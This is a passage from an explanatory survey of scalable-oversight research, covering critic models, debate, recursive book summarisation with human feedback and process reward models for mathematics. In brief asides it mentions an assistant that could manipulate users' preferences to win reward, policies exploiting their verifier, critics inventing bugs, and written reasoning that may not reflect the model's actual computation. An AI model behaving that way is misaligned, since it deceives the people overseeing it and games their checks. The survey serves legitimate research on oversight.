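Leike and colleagues note that most researchers believe P and NP are different, which suggests that many problems are easier to check than to solve. They also conclude that a finite number of levels of subtasks could cover a very wide range of tasks, because basically every formal statement that interests mathematicians needs only a finite number of alternating quantifiers.

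But the analogy doesn't show which real tasks are easier to check than to do. Saunders and colleagues give the example of a hash function, which turns data into a short code. Checking the code may mean computing it again, so checking may be no easier than computing it the first time. Finding data that produces a given code, however, is much harder than checking that it does. It's unclear which of these two tasks writing a climate policy resembles.

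The test φ also has to give the right verdict every time, and people sometimes get it wrong. According to *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026), earlier proofs about debate treat human judgements as defining what is correct. If a person can carry out a check wrongly, any guarantee depends on how often the check passes a false claim and how often the person misapplies it. Both rates would be hard to measure for a novel or a climate policy, because neither has an answer key.

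Finally, "for every y" covers every possible critique, including ones that no trained critic would find. A real critic may miss a flaw in an answer or be unable to put it into words. Saunders and colleagues found signs of the second problem on summaries, where their model was better at telling that an answer was poor than at writing a critique that showed why. The gap didn't shrink in larger models. On addition and reading-comprehension questions, the model was better at writing critiques than at telling that an answer was poor, possibly because people or a program had checked the critiques.

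### Whether help improves people's judgement

People find more flaws when a language model helps them. Saunders and colleagues asked labellers to list the flaws in short summaries that answered a question about a passage. Labellers who saw eight critiques written by a model found about 50% more flaws and took about as long overall. When the writer of a summary had planted a flaw, labellers found it 45% of the time with help and 27% without, so they weren't just accepting whatever the model wrote.

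In *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs*, McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues (2024) used reward modelling to train a stronger critic, CriticGPT, which is a real example of agent 1. Contractors planted bugs in code and rated critiques of it, and a reward model learned from the ratings. On code with naturally occurring errors, people preferred CriticGPT's critiques to human ones in 63% of cases, although the human reviewers typically had five years' experience and spent about 50 minutes on each review.

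People who worked with the critic wrote more thorough reviews than people alone, but not more thorough than the critic alone. They mainly helped by removing bugs that the critic had invented, but their reviews still contained more invented bugs than those of unaided people. In another test, contractors re-rated answers that an earlier rater had called flawless but in which the critic had reported a problem. They lowered the rating substantially in 24% of cases, compared with 6% when a second person rated "flawless" answers without a critic. The critic had selected the answers in the first group, so the comparison probably overstates how much its explanations helped.

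Finding more flaws doesn't necessarily improve comparisons, which most reward models learn from. Saunders and colleagues first tried using critiques to help people compare two answers, and counted the combined verdict of five unaided people as correct. Human-written critiques significantly improved individual judgements, but the gains from model-written critiques were "within noise". However, the answers were summaries that people could easily judge without help, which left little room for improvement. People also agreed about which of two critiques was better only around 75% of the time, the same as for answers. This is some evidence against the second assumption, under which critiques should be easier to judge.

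*Scalable Oversight for Superhuman AI via Recursive Self-Critiquing* (Wen, Lou and colleagues, 2025) tested whether judging gets easier at each level. One group of people answered multiple-choice questions, a second answered after reading two of those answers with their reasoning, a third after also reading two critiques, and so on. On school mathematics, accuracy rose from 66.3% to 82.5%, 90.6% and then 93.8%. But each final answer drew on the work of seven people, and a simple vote among seven first answers reached 85.9%. Pooling more work can therefore account for about 70% of the rise. It can account for less than half of the rise on English reading questions, where accuracy went from 49.1% to 67.2% and voting reached 57.0%.

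The results were less clear when a model wrote the answers and critiques. On harder mathematics questions, people scored 43.8% alone, 68.8% after reading two model answers, and 70.3% after reading critiques as well. The model's first answers were right 63.3% of the time, so people with help did slightly better than the model they were judging. When people also read critiques of critiques, their score fell to 65.6%. Critiques of critiques lowered accuracy in three of four such tests, by one to three questions out of 64, and raised it by five questions in the other. These changes are too small and inconsistent to show whether an extra level helps. Models that critiqued their own answers in the same way mostly failed to improve.

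The kind of help people get from an AI matters too. In *Human-AI Complementarity*, Jain, Bridgers and colleagues (2025) at Google DeepMind studied fact-checking on 1,918 sentences written by a language model. An AI checker was right 87.7% of the time, and individual people 75.1%. The researchers accepted the AI's verdict when more than 62% of its repeated attempts agreed, and gave the other 280 sentences to people, who did better than the AI on those. This raised overall accuracy to 89.3%. Showing people the search results and quotations that the AI had found raised it to 91.3%. When people also saw the AI's verdict, reasoning and confidence, they relied on the AI too much.

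These results fit the condition that helpers should do a narrower task than the judge, since finding evidence worked better than giving a verdict. But as people gained practice, the evidence stopped helping, and the more leading kinds of help made them less accurate. The method also needs some cases where people outperform the AI, and these may become rare higher up the hierarchy.

A helper with the wrong aim can make people's judgement worse. In *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (2025), a debate between two AI advisers raised people's accuracy in judging claims about COVID-19 from 63.2% to 70.1%, while a single adviser arguing for one side lowered it from 61.4% to 60.0%. *Confirmation bias* (2025) describes an earlier experiment in which judges agreed more often with stronger advisers and became less accurate as a result. Advisers in such experiments typically have to argue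 for the wrong answer half the time, which a helper that does what people intend wouldn't do. The results therefore don't refute the induction argument, but they suggest that if training fails at one level, people may not notice at the next.

Giving people two opposing helpers may reduce this danger. In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (2026), debate raised human judges' accuracy from 41.3% to 57.6%. On related topics, accuracy rose from 50.6% to 58.4%, but this change was not statistically significant. Weaker AI judges did not benefit in the same way, so developers can't assume that an AI judge could replace the human one.

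None of these experiments trained a whole hierarchy of agents. McAleese and colleagues describe critique as only the first step of recursive reward modelling. They also didn't test whether judgements made with CriticGPT's help would train a better code-writing model, because the experiment would have been too expensive. They assumed that catching more bugs would lead to a better model, but warned that a critic could introduce its own consistent biases into the training data.

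## The test on whole books

The experiments on critics and debate left open whether people can train a whole hierarchy, one level at a time. Wu and colleagues tried this with novels in 2021. They used human judgements to train a model to summarise short passages, then gave its summaries to people judging summaries of longer passages, and continued up to the whole book. They count this as a form of recursive reward modelling, in which the lower summaries help people judge the higher ones. OpenAI's *Summarizing books with human feedback* (2021) calls the project the first large-scale empirical work on scaling alignment techniques.

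The researchers used two GPT-3 models, with 6 billion and 175 billion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts). Both could read only 2,048 tokens (words or fragments of words) at once, and an average book was about 60 times too long. Splitting the books therefore made the task possible for both the models and the people checking their work. Current models can read a whole book at once, so only the people checking still need the splitting.

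### Building the tree

A program cut each book into passages of similar length, where possible at white space such as a chapter break. Every subtask had the same form, in which the model read a text and shortened it, usually by a factor of five to ten. A typical tree had four levels:

| Level | What the model read | Subtasks per book | Longest summary allowed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leaf | About 600 tokens of the book | About 200 | 128 tokens |
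| First composition | 10 to 13 leaf summaries | About 20 | 192 tokens |
| Second composition | Up to 8 summaries from the level below | About 3 (estimated from the other figures) | 384 tokens |
| Final composition | The remaining summaries | 1 | 384 tokens |

The newsletter Dynamically Typed describes the tree of summaries for *Romeo and Juliet* that OpenAI put on a demonstration page. The model turned the play's 25,433 words into 72 summaries totaling 5,809 words, then turned those into seven summaries totaling 692 words, and then into one of 116 words.

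A tree like this also makes a summary easier to check. Someone who doubts a claim in the final summary can look for it in the seven summaries below, read the ten or so leaf summaries under the right one, and then read the original passage. That means reading about 1,900 words instead of 25,433. Wu and colleagues note that tracing a claim this way works for relatively isolated facts. A claim about the mood of the whole play would have no single source.

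The model received each text along with earlier summaries from the same depth of the tree. A leaf subtask had room for a 600-token passage, the answer and about ten full-length summaries. When the model summarised the 150th passage of a novel, it might therefore have no information about events before the 140th. The researchers also tried including the preceding text instead of summaries, but this worked less well because too little of it fit in the model's input.

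Moving the cuts at random also significantly changed a book's summary, even when the model always chose its most likely next token.

### Training from the bottom up

The training books were mostly fiction, averaged over 100,000 words, and came from GPT-3's own training data. The researchers chose novels because they expected them to be the hardest books to summarise. Training repeated four steps:

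1. The best available model summarised the lower parts of a tree, which produced the input for a chosen subtask.
2. Labellers either wrote a summary of that input themselves (a demonstration) or compared two summaries by the model in training.
3. The model learned to imitate the demonstrations, and the researchers used the comparisons for reward modelling and reinforcement learning.
4. The researchers started again with the improved model.

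Labellers judged whether a summary covered the important points, was accurate and made sense on its own. Higher in the tree, they also considered whether it described larger themes instead of listing events. They judged each summary relative to its length, so the model couldn't do better just by writing more. They compared it only with the text the model had been given, which for a composition meant other summaries.

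Reinforcement learning always started from the latest model trained by imitation rather than the previous reinforcement learning policy, because the researchers had found that reinforcement learning made the model's outputs less varied. At one point the model strongly favoured summaries that opened with a character's name and the word "reflects".

The researchers first trained the model on the opening 10 to 13 passages of each book. They then added the composition directly above those passages, completing what they call the first subtree, and later trained on subtasks from the whole tree. Starting at the top would have wasted people's time, because a composition is hardly worth judging if the summaries it combines are bad. The researchers moved on when the model seemed "good enough", without a fixed test.

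Because no reward passed between subtasks, the researchers could train on any part of the tree separately. They later thought they should have made the leaf subtasks smaller, because reward modelling worked less well on 600-token passages than on Reddit posts.

### What the labels cost

For a leaf subtask, a labeller took about 2.5 minutes to read the passage and 4 minutes to write a summary, or 6.5 minutes in all. Comparing two summaries took about 1.5 minutes after reading. Labellers usually compared all three pairs among three summaries of one passage, so they read the passage once for three comparisons. In practice, each comparison took 1.8 minutes in total. The third comparison in each set was partly redundant, because someone who prefers a to b and b to c will usually prefer a to c.

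The figure of "over 50 times" compares the time needed to read and summarise a whole book, at least 780 minutes, with the time needed for one decomposed subtask. Across the tree, a demonstration or a set of three comparisons generally took 10 to 15 minutes, and 780 divided by 15 is 52. A single leaf comparison took 1.8 minutes, which would make the ratio over 400.

The ratio applies to a single training example, not a whole book. If people wrote all 200 leaf summaries for a book at 6.5 minutes each, they would need almost 22 hours before starting on the compositions, which is longer than it takes to read and summarise the book directly. Splitting saved time only because people labelled a few subtasks from each book and the model did the rest.

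The comparison also assumes that each reading of a book produces one summary. Wu and colleagues acknowledge that writing several summaries per reading would take less time per summary, but they found it difficult to get people to write distinct ones. Judging several summaries after one reading is easier. In the final evaluation, the researchers generated at least 18 model summaries of each book. A person who read a book for 12 hours and rated 18 of its summaries would have spent about 40 minutes of reading per rating. Training on whole-book judgements might therefore take much less human time than the headline figure suggests, although the judgements would cover few books. The researchers didn't try it, because they thought training on whole books was probably infeasible with simple methods.

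### Imitation and reinforcement learning

Collecting comparisons is worthwhile only if they improve the model more than the same effort spent on demonstrations. The researchers tested this on the opening passages, using the 6-billion-parameter model. They trained three versions of it by imitation, on about 5,000, 10,000 and 20,000 demonstrations. They then gave each of the two versions trained on the smaller sets a round of reinforcement learning, using about as many comparisons as that version had demonstrations. The hours below are calculated from 6.5 minutes per demonstration and 1.8 minutes per comparison.

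| Labels | Labelling time | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 10,000 demonstrations | About 1,080 hours | Baseline |
| 5,000 demonstrations and 5,000 comparisons | About 690 hours | About as good |
| 20,000 demonstrations | About 2,170 hours | Baseline |
| 10,000 demonstrations and 10,000 comparisons | About 1,380 hours | Significantly better |

Per label, comparisons were about as useful as demonstrations at first and considerably more useful later, when further demonstrations were adding little. Per hour, comparisons were more useful throughout. This is surprising, because a comparison carries at most one bit of information and a written summary may carry thousands. A likely reason is that a comparison concerns the model's own current outputs, so its information is about choices the model makes.

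The result supports the researchers' order of imitation first, then comparisons once the model is competent. But it comes from one small model, a single round of reinforcement learning and leaf subtasks only. The researchers chose leaves to save time, and they ran no equivalent test for compositions, where inputs are worse and each judgement takes longer.

### Results on forty new books

A fair test needed books that GPT-3 had never seen. GPT-3 did extremely well on a standard set of questions about books and film scripts even without a summary, presumably because it remembered the texts. Wu and colleagues therefore evaluated the finished models on the 40 most popular books of 2020, according to the website Goodreads. Two labellers read each book, wrote their own summaries, and rated the models' summaries and each other's from 1 to 7. The reading alone would have taken about 960 hours. The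 labellers agreed nearly 80% of the time on which of two model summaries was better.

Over 5% of the summaries from the best 175-billion-parameter model received a 6, which according to OpenAI is similar to the average for human-written summaries, and over 15% received a 5. The great majority of the model's summaries scored below the human average, and their own average was far below it. Ratings for whole books were significantly lower than ratings for any single kind of subtask.

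The larger model's summaries were significantly better after reinforcement learning than after imitation training alone, even though the researchers gave the imitation model an advantage by choosing its sampling settings on the test books. The gain was smaller for the 6-billion-parameter model.

The worst summaries had errors that a reader could notice without knowing the book. In a summary of *In an Instant* that received a 2, a character called Mo dies in a crash in the first paragraph and attends a wedding in the last. In the novel, someone else dies. Labellers reported confusion between characters most often. They also found the models often missed the point of a book. One summary of Barack Obama's memoir *A Promised Land* never mentioned that he was president.

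Non-fiction was easier to summarize. Six of the 40 books were non-fiction, and four of those ranked first, second, fourth and fifth by the average rating of their model summaries. This is weak evidence about other tasks, but a climate report might suit this kind of splitting better than a novel because its sections depend less on one another.

### Why the first subtree was enough

Some of the models trained only on the first subtree of each book, which is the opening 10 to 13 passages and the composition above them, or about 6% of an average book. They never trained on a later chapter or on a composition of compositions, but their summaries of whole books were about as good as those of models trained on the full tree.

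Other tests gave the same result. On BookSum, a benchmark of older books, the first-subtree model scored 43.2 on a measure of word overlap with human summaries, and the full-tree model scored 41.5. Another model also answered questions about books slightly better from the first-subtree model's summaries than from the full-tree model's.

The design of the tree probably explains much of this. A composition task near the top looks almost the same to the model as one near the bottom, because both involve shortening several summaries into one. This is the experiment's most encouraging result for limiting the human work that oversight requires. If a model can learn the upper levels from the lower ones, people can concentrate on the subtasks that are quickest to judge, and longer books don't require more labels. A climate report would be a harder test, because deciding between two policies has little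 in common with finding out how much food people waste.

The result can also be read less favourably. Matching the full-tree models was a low standard, because those models were disappointing. The first-subtree models may have generalised well, or the full-tree models may not have learned what they should have from training higher in the tree.

### Why training on the full tree didn't help

The last 175-billion-parameter model trained with more labels from the whole tree was noticeably worse than the one before it. The added labels should have improved the summaries, since they covered exactly the subtasks in which the model had no practice. The researchers noticed the decline before the final evaluation and had already committed to using the earlier model for their other results.

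One possible cause is distribution shift caused by the model's own training. Suppose a model learns to combine leaf summaries written by its previous version, and the same round of training makes its own leaf summaries denser. When it summarises a new book, it has to combine denser summaries than any it trained on. Training on the new summaries changes the model again, so its training is always slightly out of date. The effect is worse later in the book and higher in the tree, where the model wrote more of the input. It also affects the reward model, which learned from judgements about older inputs.

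Full-tree training reduced this problem but did not remove it. The policy wrote a set of neighbouring summaries and then practised combining them, so it worked directly from its own summaries. The rest of the tree still came from an earlier model, because the researchers had generated the trees in advance. Letting each episode cover more of the tree would give the policy more realistic inputs, but it would also take the reward model further from its training inputs, and the same computing budget would cover fewer trees.

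Wu and colleagues did not measure the size of this shift, but they found that extra training on leaf subtasks generally improved ratings for the compositions above them. The benefit of better inputs evidently outweighed any harm from unfamiliar ones, at least at the lowest two levels.

Poor inputs are also hard for people to judge, and labellers agreed with each other less when they found the input summaries less coherent. Input quality fell towards the top of the tree, so the comparisons there were less reliable. A reward model trained on those comparisons would learn less from each one, and a developer who moves up the tree too early would be paying people for unreliable comparisons.

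The choice of subtasks may also have been wrong. Leaves make up about 90% of the subtasks in a real tree, but only about a third of those used in full-tree reinforcement learning. Compared with the best first-subtree model, the best full-tree model was better at compositions and worse at lower levels, and the two effects roughly cancelled out. This explanation fits the lack of improvement, but it fits the final decline less well, because the last model received lower ratings at every level, including the compositions it had practised most. The last model might still have become better at composing and received lower ratings only because its leaf summaries had deteriorated.

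The researchers also say they did little tuning of the larger model's training settings because each run was expensive. Most of these explanations account for a lack of progress but not for a decline. The researchers first suspected that the imitation model or the reward model had deteriorated, but neither had become significantly worse at the lower levels on the standard measures. They couldn't rule out that the reward model generalised worse during reinforcement learning, that the training code had a bug, or that the runs differed by chance.

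A decline in one model that may be due to chance is weak evidence that training on higher levels does harm. The lack of any clear benefit is a more serious problem for recursive reward modelling, which is meant to let people give useful feedback at levels they couldn't otherwise judge. In this experiment, people gave feedback at those levels, but it didn't make the finished summaries better than feedback on the opening chapters alone.

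### Later work without the reward model

Later researchers and developers kept the tree but often dropped the training. *BooookScore* (Chang, Goyal and colleagues, 2023) describes a simplified version in which a user asks an existing model to summarise each chunk of a book and then merge the summaries, and no reward model trained for the subtasks scores the results. *BookAsSumQA* (2025) still uses this method, with chunks of 2,048 tokens, for books that exceed a model's context window. It is unclear whether anyone has repeated the original experiment with a newer model and human feedback at each level, so the full-tree puzzle may be unsolved.

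Chang and colleagues used GPT-4 to summarise 100 recent books and paid annotators to mark confusing passages in the summaries. They compared merging with a method in which the model reads the chunks in order and keeps updating one summary. Annotators marked 353 problems in the merged summaries and 840 in the updated ones. They preferred the updated summaries for detail, 83% to 11%, but slightly preferred the merged ones overall, 54% to 44%.

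The study's tests of chunk size suggest that a large number of subtasks doesn't make a summary less coherent. An average book in the study has about 93 leaves with chunks of 2,048 tokens, and three with chunks of 88,000. In the merged summaries that Claude 2 produced, 91.1% of sentences had no detected coherence error with small chunks, and 90.3% with large ones. With continuous updating, the share rose from 78.6% with small chunks to 90.9% with large ones. But the annotators and the automatic scorer were given only the summaries, so a fluent summary of events that aren't in the book would have scored well.

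Accuracy is more of a problem for merging. Ou and Lapata (2025), in *Context-Aware Hierarchical Merging for Long Document Summarization*, warn that repeated merging can amplify hallucinations, which are statements that the source doesn't support. On legal and narrative texts, Llama 3.1 models consistently did better when they were given relevant parts of the original document while merging than when they merged summaries alone. GPT-3's context window was too small for much of this, so some of the errors in the 2021 summaries may have come from the window and not from decomposition itself.

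### What longer context windows changed

Many models can now read a whole novel at once. *Attention Flows* (Hicke, Hamilton and colleagues, 2026) tested nine models with windows of more than 500,000 tokens on 150 novels, the longest of which had 488,101 tokens. The study matched each sentence of the models' summaries to the chapters it described and compared the pattern with that of Wikipedia plot summaries. The models' summaries gave more weight to the ends of the books than the human-written ones did.

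*FABLES* (2024) had found the same tendency in two of the strongest models of its time, Claude 3 Opus and GPT-4 Turbo, and that all the models it tested frequently left out key events. Labellers of the 2021 models reported the opposite tendency, to dwell on earlier material. Reading the whole text at once has thus not given models a human sense of what matters in a story. Longer windows have not removed false statements either, according to *LongNovel* (2026), which tests whether models can detect them in summaries of texts of up to about 100,000 tokens.

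Longer context windows allow a model to do a task one way while people check it another way. Wu and colleagues suggested training a single model to summarize a book directly by imitating the output of the whole tree, but this would have required a very large window. A developer could now train such a model, or could let a model write the summary in one pass and use a tree only to help people judge it.

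The models in the 2026 studies no longer needed the books split, but people still read no faster, so the studies split up the checking. For the Chinese novels in *LongNovel*, one annotator summarised each section of 2,000 to 6,000 tokens, two others revised the summary, and the researchers joined the summaries to cover longer stretches. Hicke and colleagues used a model to match sentences to chapters, and gave it one chapter at a time because they feared that a checker given the whole novel would make the same mistakes as the models it was checking.

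## The case for labelling each step right or wrong

People comparing two outputs must pick one even when both are wrong. In mathematics, researchers more often have each step of a solution labelled right or wrong, and they train a process reward model to predict those labels.

Checking only the final answer would take less work, but it would miss wrong reasoning that leads to a right answer. *Solving math word problems with process- and outcome-based feedback* (Uesato, Kushman and colleagues, 2022) gives the example of a man who uses six face masks a day. Asked how many he uses in two days, a model explained that "there are 2 days in a day", multiplied six by two, and correctly answered 12. Rewarding the final answer would reinforce that explanation.

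Step labels also make it easier to learn from failures, because they show where the error is. Lightman, Kosaraju and colleagues (2023) point out in *Let's Verify Step by Step* that most attempts at a hard problem contain an error somewhere, so a reward model learns little from a label that marks the whole attempt as wrong.

Another argument is about safety. An assistant rewarded for users' overall satisfaction could learn to change their preferences into ones that are easier to satisfy. Uesato and colleagues argue that if people judge each action separately, a later change in preferences doesn't affect the reward for the action that caused it. But people then have to understand every action. Judging each decision in a computer chip's design, for example, takes detailed expert knowledge, while people can judge the finished chip by its size and power consumption. A model's written steps also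 may not match the computation that produced its answer.

### From the first mistake to a probability

Annotators working for Uesato and colleagues saw a problem, a reference solution and a model's solution, and marked the first step with a major mistake. A step had a major mistake if it was incorrect or if someone would have to undo it before reaching the right answer. All steps before it were labelled 1, and that step and all later ones were labelled 0.

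If a model solves 3x + 5 = 20 by wrongly writing 3x = 18 and then x = 6, both lines get a 0. A label of 1 therefore means all the steps so far are correct.

Lightman and colleagues' labellers marked steps as positive, negative or neutral, using neutral for steps that were ambiguous or technically valid but unhelpful. They mostly stopped at the first negative step, so later steps had no labels.

A process reward model reads the problem and the solution up to a given step, and outputs a probability r that the step deserves the label 1. For a label y, the usual training loss is:

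loss = −[y ln r + (1 − y) ln(1 − r)]

If r is 0.9, the loss is 0.11 when the step is correct and 2.30 when it is wrong. If 90% of similar steps are correct, the average loss is lowest at r = 0.9. Adding a constant to every score would change the loss, so training determines the absolute level of the scores, which comparisons leave undetermined. Developers can use a score such as 0.9 as a pass mark if they check it against labelled examples.

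### Combining the step scores

To choose between whole solutions, developers need to combine each solution's step scores into one score. The table applies four rules for combining scores to two solutions. Solution A has four steps that each score 0.90, and solution B has steps that score 0.99, 0.70, 0.99 and 0.99.

| Rule | Assumption | A | B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Product | Each score is the chance that a step is correct if all earlier ones are | 0.66 | 0.68 |
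| Minimum | A solution is only as good as its weakest step | 0.90 | 0.70 |
| Last step | Each score already covers all the earlier steps | 0.90 | 0.99 |
| Mean | Good steps can make up for a bad one | 0.90 | 0.92 |

If each score is the probability that a step is correct given that all earlier steps are correct, the product of the scores is exactly the probability that every step is correct, even if the steps aren't independent. Labels that stop at the first error fit this assumption. Lightman and colleagues used the product and noted that it slightly favours short solutions. Five steps at 0.98 give 0.90, while 20 give 0.67. If the scores are accurate, this preference is justified, because the longer solution is more likely to contain an error.

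Scoring a solution by its lowest step score ignores small doubts that add up over many steps. It makes more sense than multiplying the step scores when several low scores reflect the same suspected mistake, because the product would count that mistake more than once.

When each label covers all the steps so far, as in the work of Uesato and colleagues, the last score is the natural choice for rating the whole solution. Suppose a solution has ten steps, each with a 5% chance of being wrong if the earlier steps are correct. The last score should then be about 0.60, the chance that the whole solution is correct. Multiplying all ten scores would give 0.06, because it would count doubts about early steps repeatedly.

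Averaging the step scores is the riskiest rule, because a solution with nine perfect steps and one fatal error still scores 0.9. In *Inducing Process Supervision from Outcome-Only Reinforcement Learning*, Fan, Cong and colleagues (2026) use the average only after discarding solutions that their verifier marked wrong.

The choice made little difference in the one direct test. Lightman and colleagues tried both the product and the minimum of the step scores, counting neutral steps first as correct and then as incorrect. Accuracy across the four combinations ranged from 77.4% to 78.2% on 500 problems, a difference of four problems.

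### Grade-school problems in 2022

Uesato and colleagues at DeepMind ran what they describe as the first comprehensive comparison of step and outcome feedback on a task in ordinary language. They used a 70-billion-parameter model and GSM8K, a set of grade-school word problems. After removing unreliable annotations, they had 1,560 labelled solutions with 9,856 step labels.

In the table, final-answer error is the share of problems that a method got wrong, and reasoning error is the share of correctly answered problems whose solution contained a wrong step. "Imitation" means training on human-written solutions, and "prompt" means starting from a model that had seen only five examples. The reinforcement learning repeatedly trained the model to imitate its own best samples.

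| Training of the policy | Choice among 96 samples | Final-answer error | Reasoning error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt, then reinforcement on final answers | Majority vote | 23.5% | 19.8% |
| Imitation | Majority vote | 22.3% | 11.4% |
| Imitation, then reinforcement on final answers | Majority vote | 20.2% | 12.1% |
| Prompt, then reinforcement on final answers | Outcome reward model | 16.6% | 12.4% |
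| Imitation | Outcome reward model | 14.8% | 4.4% |
| Imitation, then reinforcement on final answers | Outcome reward model | 14.2% | 3.7% |
| Imitation | Process reward model | 14.1% | 3.5% |
| Prompt, then reinforcement on outcome reward model | Outcome reward model | 13.8% | 5.5% |
| Imitation, then reinforcement on outcome reward model | Outcome reward model | 12.7% | 3.4% |
| Imitation, then reinforcement on process reward model | Process reward model | 12.9% | 3.8% |

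Training on final answers alone gave nearly the same final-answer error as imitating full solutions, but many more reasoning errors. Using either kind of reward model to choose among the imitation model's samples cut reasoning errors by more than half.

These figures are little evidence that step labels made a better reward model than outcome labels did. Annotators checked 200 solutions per method, so the difference between 4.4% and 3.5% is about two solutions. The two kinds of training also weren't fully separate, because the process reward model started as a copy of the outcome reward model. The 1,560 solutions were too few to train it from scratch.

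The outcome reward model learned to predict, after each step, whether the final answer would be right. The researchers were surprised that its predictions matched the human step labels 85% of the time, but the outcome labels only 77% of the time. They suspect that recognising a correct step is easier for a model than working out the answer. The outcome labels may also explain part of the gap. When a solution starts well and fails later, its early steps still get the outcome label "incorrect", which no model could reliably predict from those steps alone.

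Uesato and colleagues warn that the effect may be specific to mathematics, where wrong steps rarely lead to right answers. But a misleading paragraph in a climate report might make readers rate the report more highly.

The experiment also tested using the scores to decide which problems to answer. When the system withheld its answers to the 30% of problems with the lowest scores, the final-answer error on the rest fell from 14.1% to 2.7%. This works only if scores are comparable between problems.

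### Competition problems in 2023

Lightman and colleagues at OpenAI collected far more labels on harder problems. Their dataset, PRM800K, has about 800,000 step labels on 75,000 solutions to 12,000 competition mathematics problems from the MATH benchmark. They built their reward models from GPT-4 and tested them only by best-of-n, without training the policy against the scores.

The process reward model solved 78.2% of the 500 test problems when choosing among 1,860 solutions per problem. It clearly beat both the outcome reward model and majority voting, and its lead grew with the number of solutions. The outcome reward model did only slightly better than majority voting. On more than 200 questions from recent science and mathematics exams, with 100 solutions each, the process reward model got 72.9%, the outcome reward model 63.8% and majority voting 61.3%.

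The two reward models had different training sets, so the researchers ran a fairer comparison with smaller models. They used the large process reward model in place of human labellers and gave the same solutions either step labels or outcome labels. Step labels worked better with every amount of data. A few step labels performed about as well as many outcome labels, which may explain why the 2022 experiment found so little difference.

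Labellers' time was the main expense, so the researchers mostly showed them "convincing wrong-answer solutions". These had a wrong final answer but a high score from the current reward model, which must have misjudged at least one step. In a simulation with model-generated labels, choosing solutions this way made each label about 2.6 times as useful as choosing them at random. Retraining the model used to choose solutions as labels came in was unstable and gave no further benefit.

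This saving depends on knowing which final answers are wrong. A developer could not search for convincing but wrong answers about food waste without first having someone check the answers.

The finished reward model still missed some errors. In one problem, two people have identical bags, each holding five balls of different colours. One ball moves from the first bag to the second, then one moves back, and the question is how likely the bags are to end up identical again. The solution counted five favourable outcomes out of 30 and missed that the second person could return either of two balls of the same colour. The reward model accepted the step, although the correct probability is 1/3, not 1/6.

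Language models have since become much better at both benchmarks. By early 2025, a majority vote among eight answers from a 7-billion-parameter model scored 96.7% on GSM8K and 87.1% on MATH. The two experiments are still useful for comparing kinds of label, but their scores are out of date.

### Labels from sampled continuations

Human step labels are too expensive for most developers, so they have looked for ways to label steps automatically. In *Math-Shepherd*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2023) define a good step as one that can lead to the right answer. To label a step, a model continues the solution from that point several times, and a program checks each final answer. The step can then get a hard label, which is 1 if any continuation succeeds, or a soft label, which is the share of continuations that succeed.

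With eight continuations per step, this method labelled about 440,000 solutions without human help. On 500 MATH problems with 256 solutions each, the resulting reward model raised the accuracy of one 67-billion-parameter policy to 47.0%, compared with 45.3% for an outcome reward model and 45.4% for a majority vote. In reinforcement learning, it raised a smaller policy's accuracy on MATH from 28.6% to 33.0%, compared with 31.3% for an outcome reward model.

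The labels are noisy because they depend on the model that writes the continuations. Suppose a step is wrong, but the model corrects the error in 20% of its continuations. The chance that at least one of eight continuations succeeds is 1 − 0.8⁸, so the wrong step gets a hard label of "correct" 83% of the time. If a step is right but the problem is so hard that only 5% of continuations succeed, the step gets a hard label of "incorrect" 66% of the time. Soft labels don't solve the problem, because on average the wrong step would get 0.20 and the right one 0.05.

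In *The Lessons of Developing Process Reward Models in Mathematical Reasoning*, Zhang, Zheng and colleagues (2025) from Alibaba's Qwen team trained similar reward models on different labels and tested them on ProcessBench. This benchmark has 3,400 solutions, and for each one a verifier must find the first wrong step or report that there isn't one. Its F1 score is the harmonic mean of accuracy on flawed solutions and accuracy on correct ones, so a verifier can't score well by accepting everything.

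| Source of labels | Solutions | ProcessBench F1 | Best-of-8 accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sampled continuations, *Math-Shepherd* data | 440,000 | 28.9 | 64.3% |
| Sampled continuations, Qwen team's data | 860,000 | 40.1 | 65.9% |
| A language model judging each step | 860,000 | 46.5 | 65.3% |
| People (PRM800K) | 264,000 | 56.5 | 64.9% |

The model trained on human labels was the best at finding errors, and it had the least training data. On the hardest group of problems, it scored 44.3, while the model trained on labels from the team's sampled continuations scored 19.8. Even so, it found the first error in only about 30% of the flawed solutions in that group.

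In the best-of-8 test, the order was nearly reversed, and no reward model beat a majority vote, which scored 66.2%. Best-of-8 counts only whether the chosen solution has the right final answer, so a verifier loses a point for correctly rejecting a solution that reached the right answer through bad reasoning. Many of the earlier gains for step labels came from tests like this, so they are weaker evidence of the reward models' ability to check reasoning than they seem.

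Zhang and colleagues attribute the poor labels to measuring whether continuations succeed, which depends partly on what a model does after the step. The step's correctness depends only on the step itself and what came before it. They got better results by keeping only the solutions where sampled continuations and a judging model agreed on where the first error was. Training on the remaining data, about 40% of the original, worked as well on ProcessBench as training on the full set of judge labels.

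### Labels from repeated checks

Labelling steps by sampling continuations also requires a known final answer, which many tasks don't have. In *ScalePRM* (2025), Rahman, Gorantla and colleagues had one language model check every solution 16 times and took a majority vote on each step, without using the right answer. They then trained a 14-billion-parameter verifier on the results.

This verifier scored 67.5 on ProcessBench. One trained on single checks scored 63.9, and one trained on checks by a model that knew the right answer scored 66.4. Knowing the answer evidently didn't help. The researchers say it made the checker too lenient when the final answer was right and too strict when the final answer was wrong. On 788 steps the researchers labelled themselves, the majority vote agreed with their labels 89% of the time, and a single check agreed 76% of the time.

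Voting removes errors that vary from one check to the next. But if the checking model has learned something false about food waste, all 16 checks may repeat the error, and the vote will make it look more certain. Although the method needs no answer key, such shared errors are probably its main weakness on fuzzy tasks.

Rahman and colleagues also compared verifiers that output only verdicts with verifiers that explain each verdict first. The explanations slightly lowered the ProcessBench score, from 67.5 to 65.7, but made the verifier more useful in training. Averaged over six mathematics benchmarks, a policy rewarded by the explaining verifier scored 47.4%, compared with 44.1% for one rewarded by the verdict-only verifier and 43.9% for one rewarded for matching known answers. They had to stop the policy from exploiting the verifier.

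### A verifier trained only on outcomes

A method called TIPS, which Fan and colleagues published in September 2026, provides a stronger version of the 2022 finding that outcome training can produce a model that checks steps. A language model reads a solution, writes out its reasoning, labels each step, and then predicts whether the whole solution is correct. It is trained without step labels from anyone else, getting a reward of 1 if its final prediction is right and 0 otherwise.

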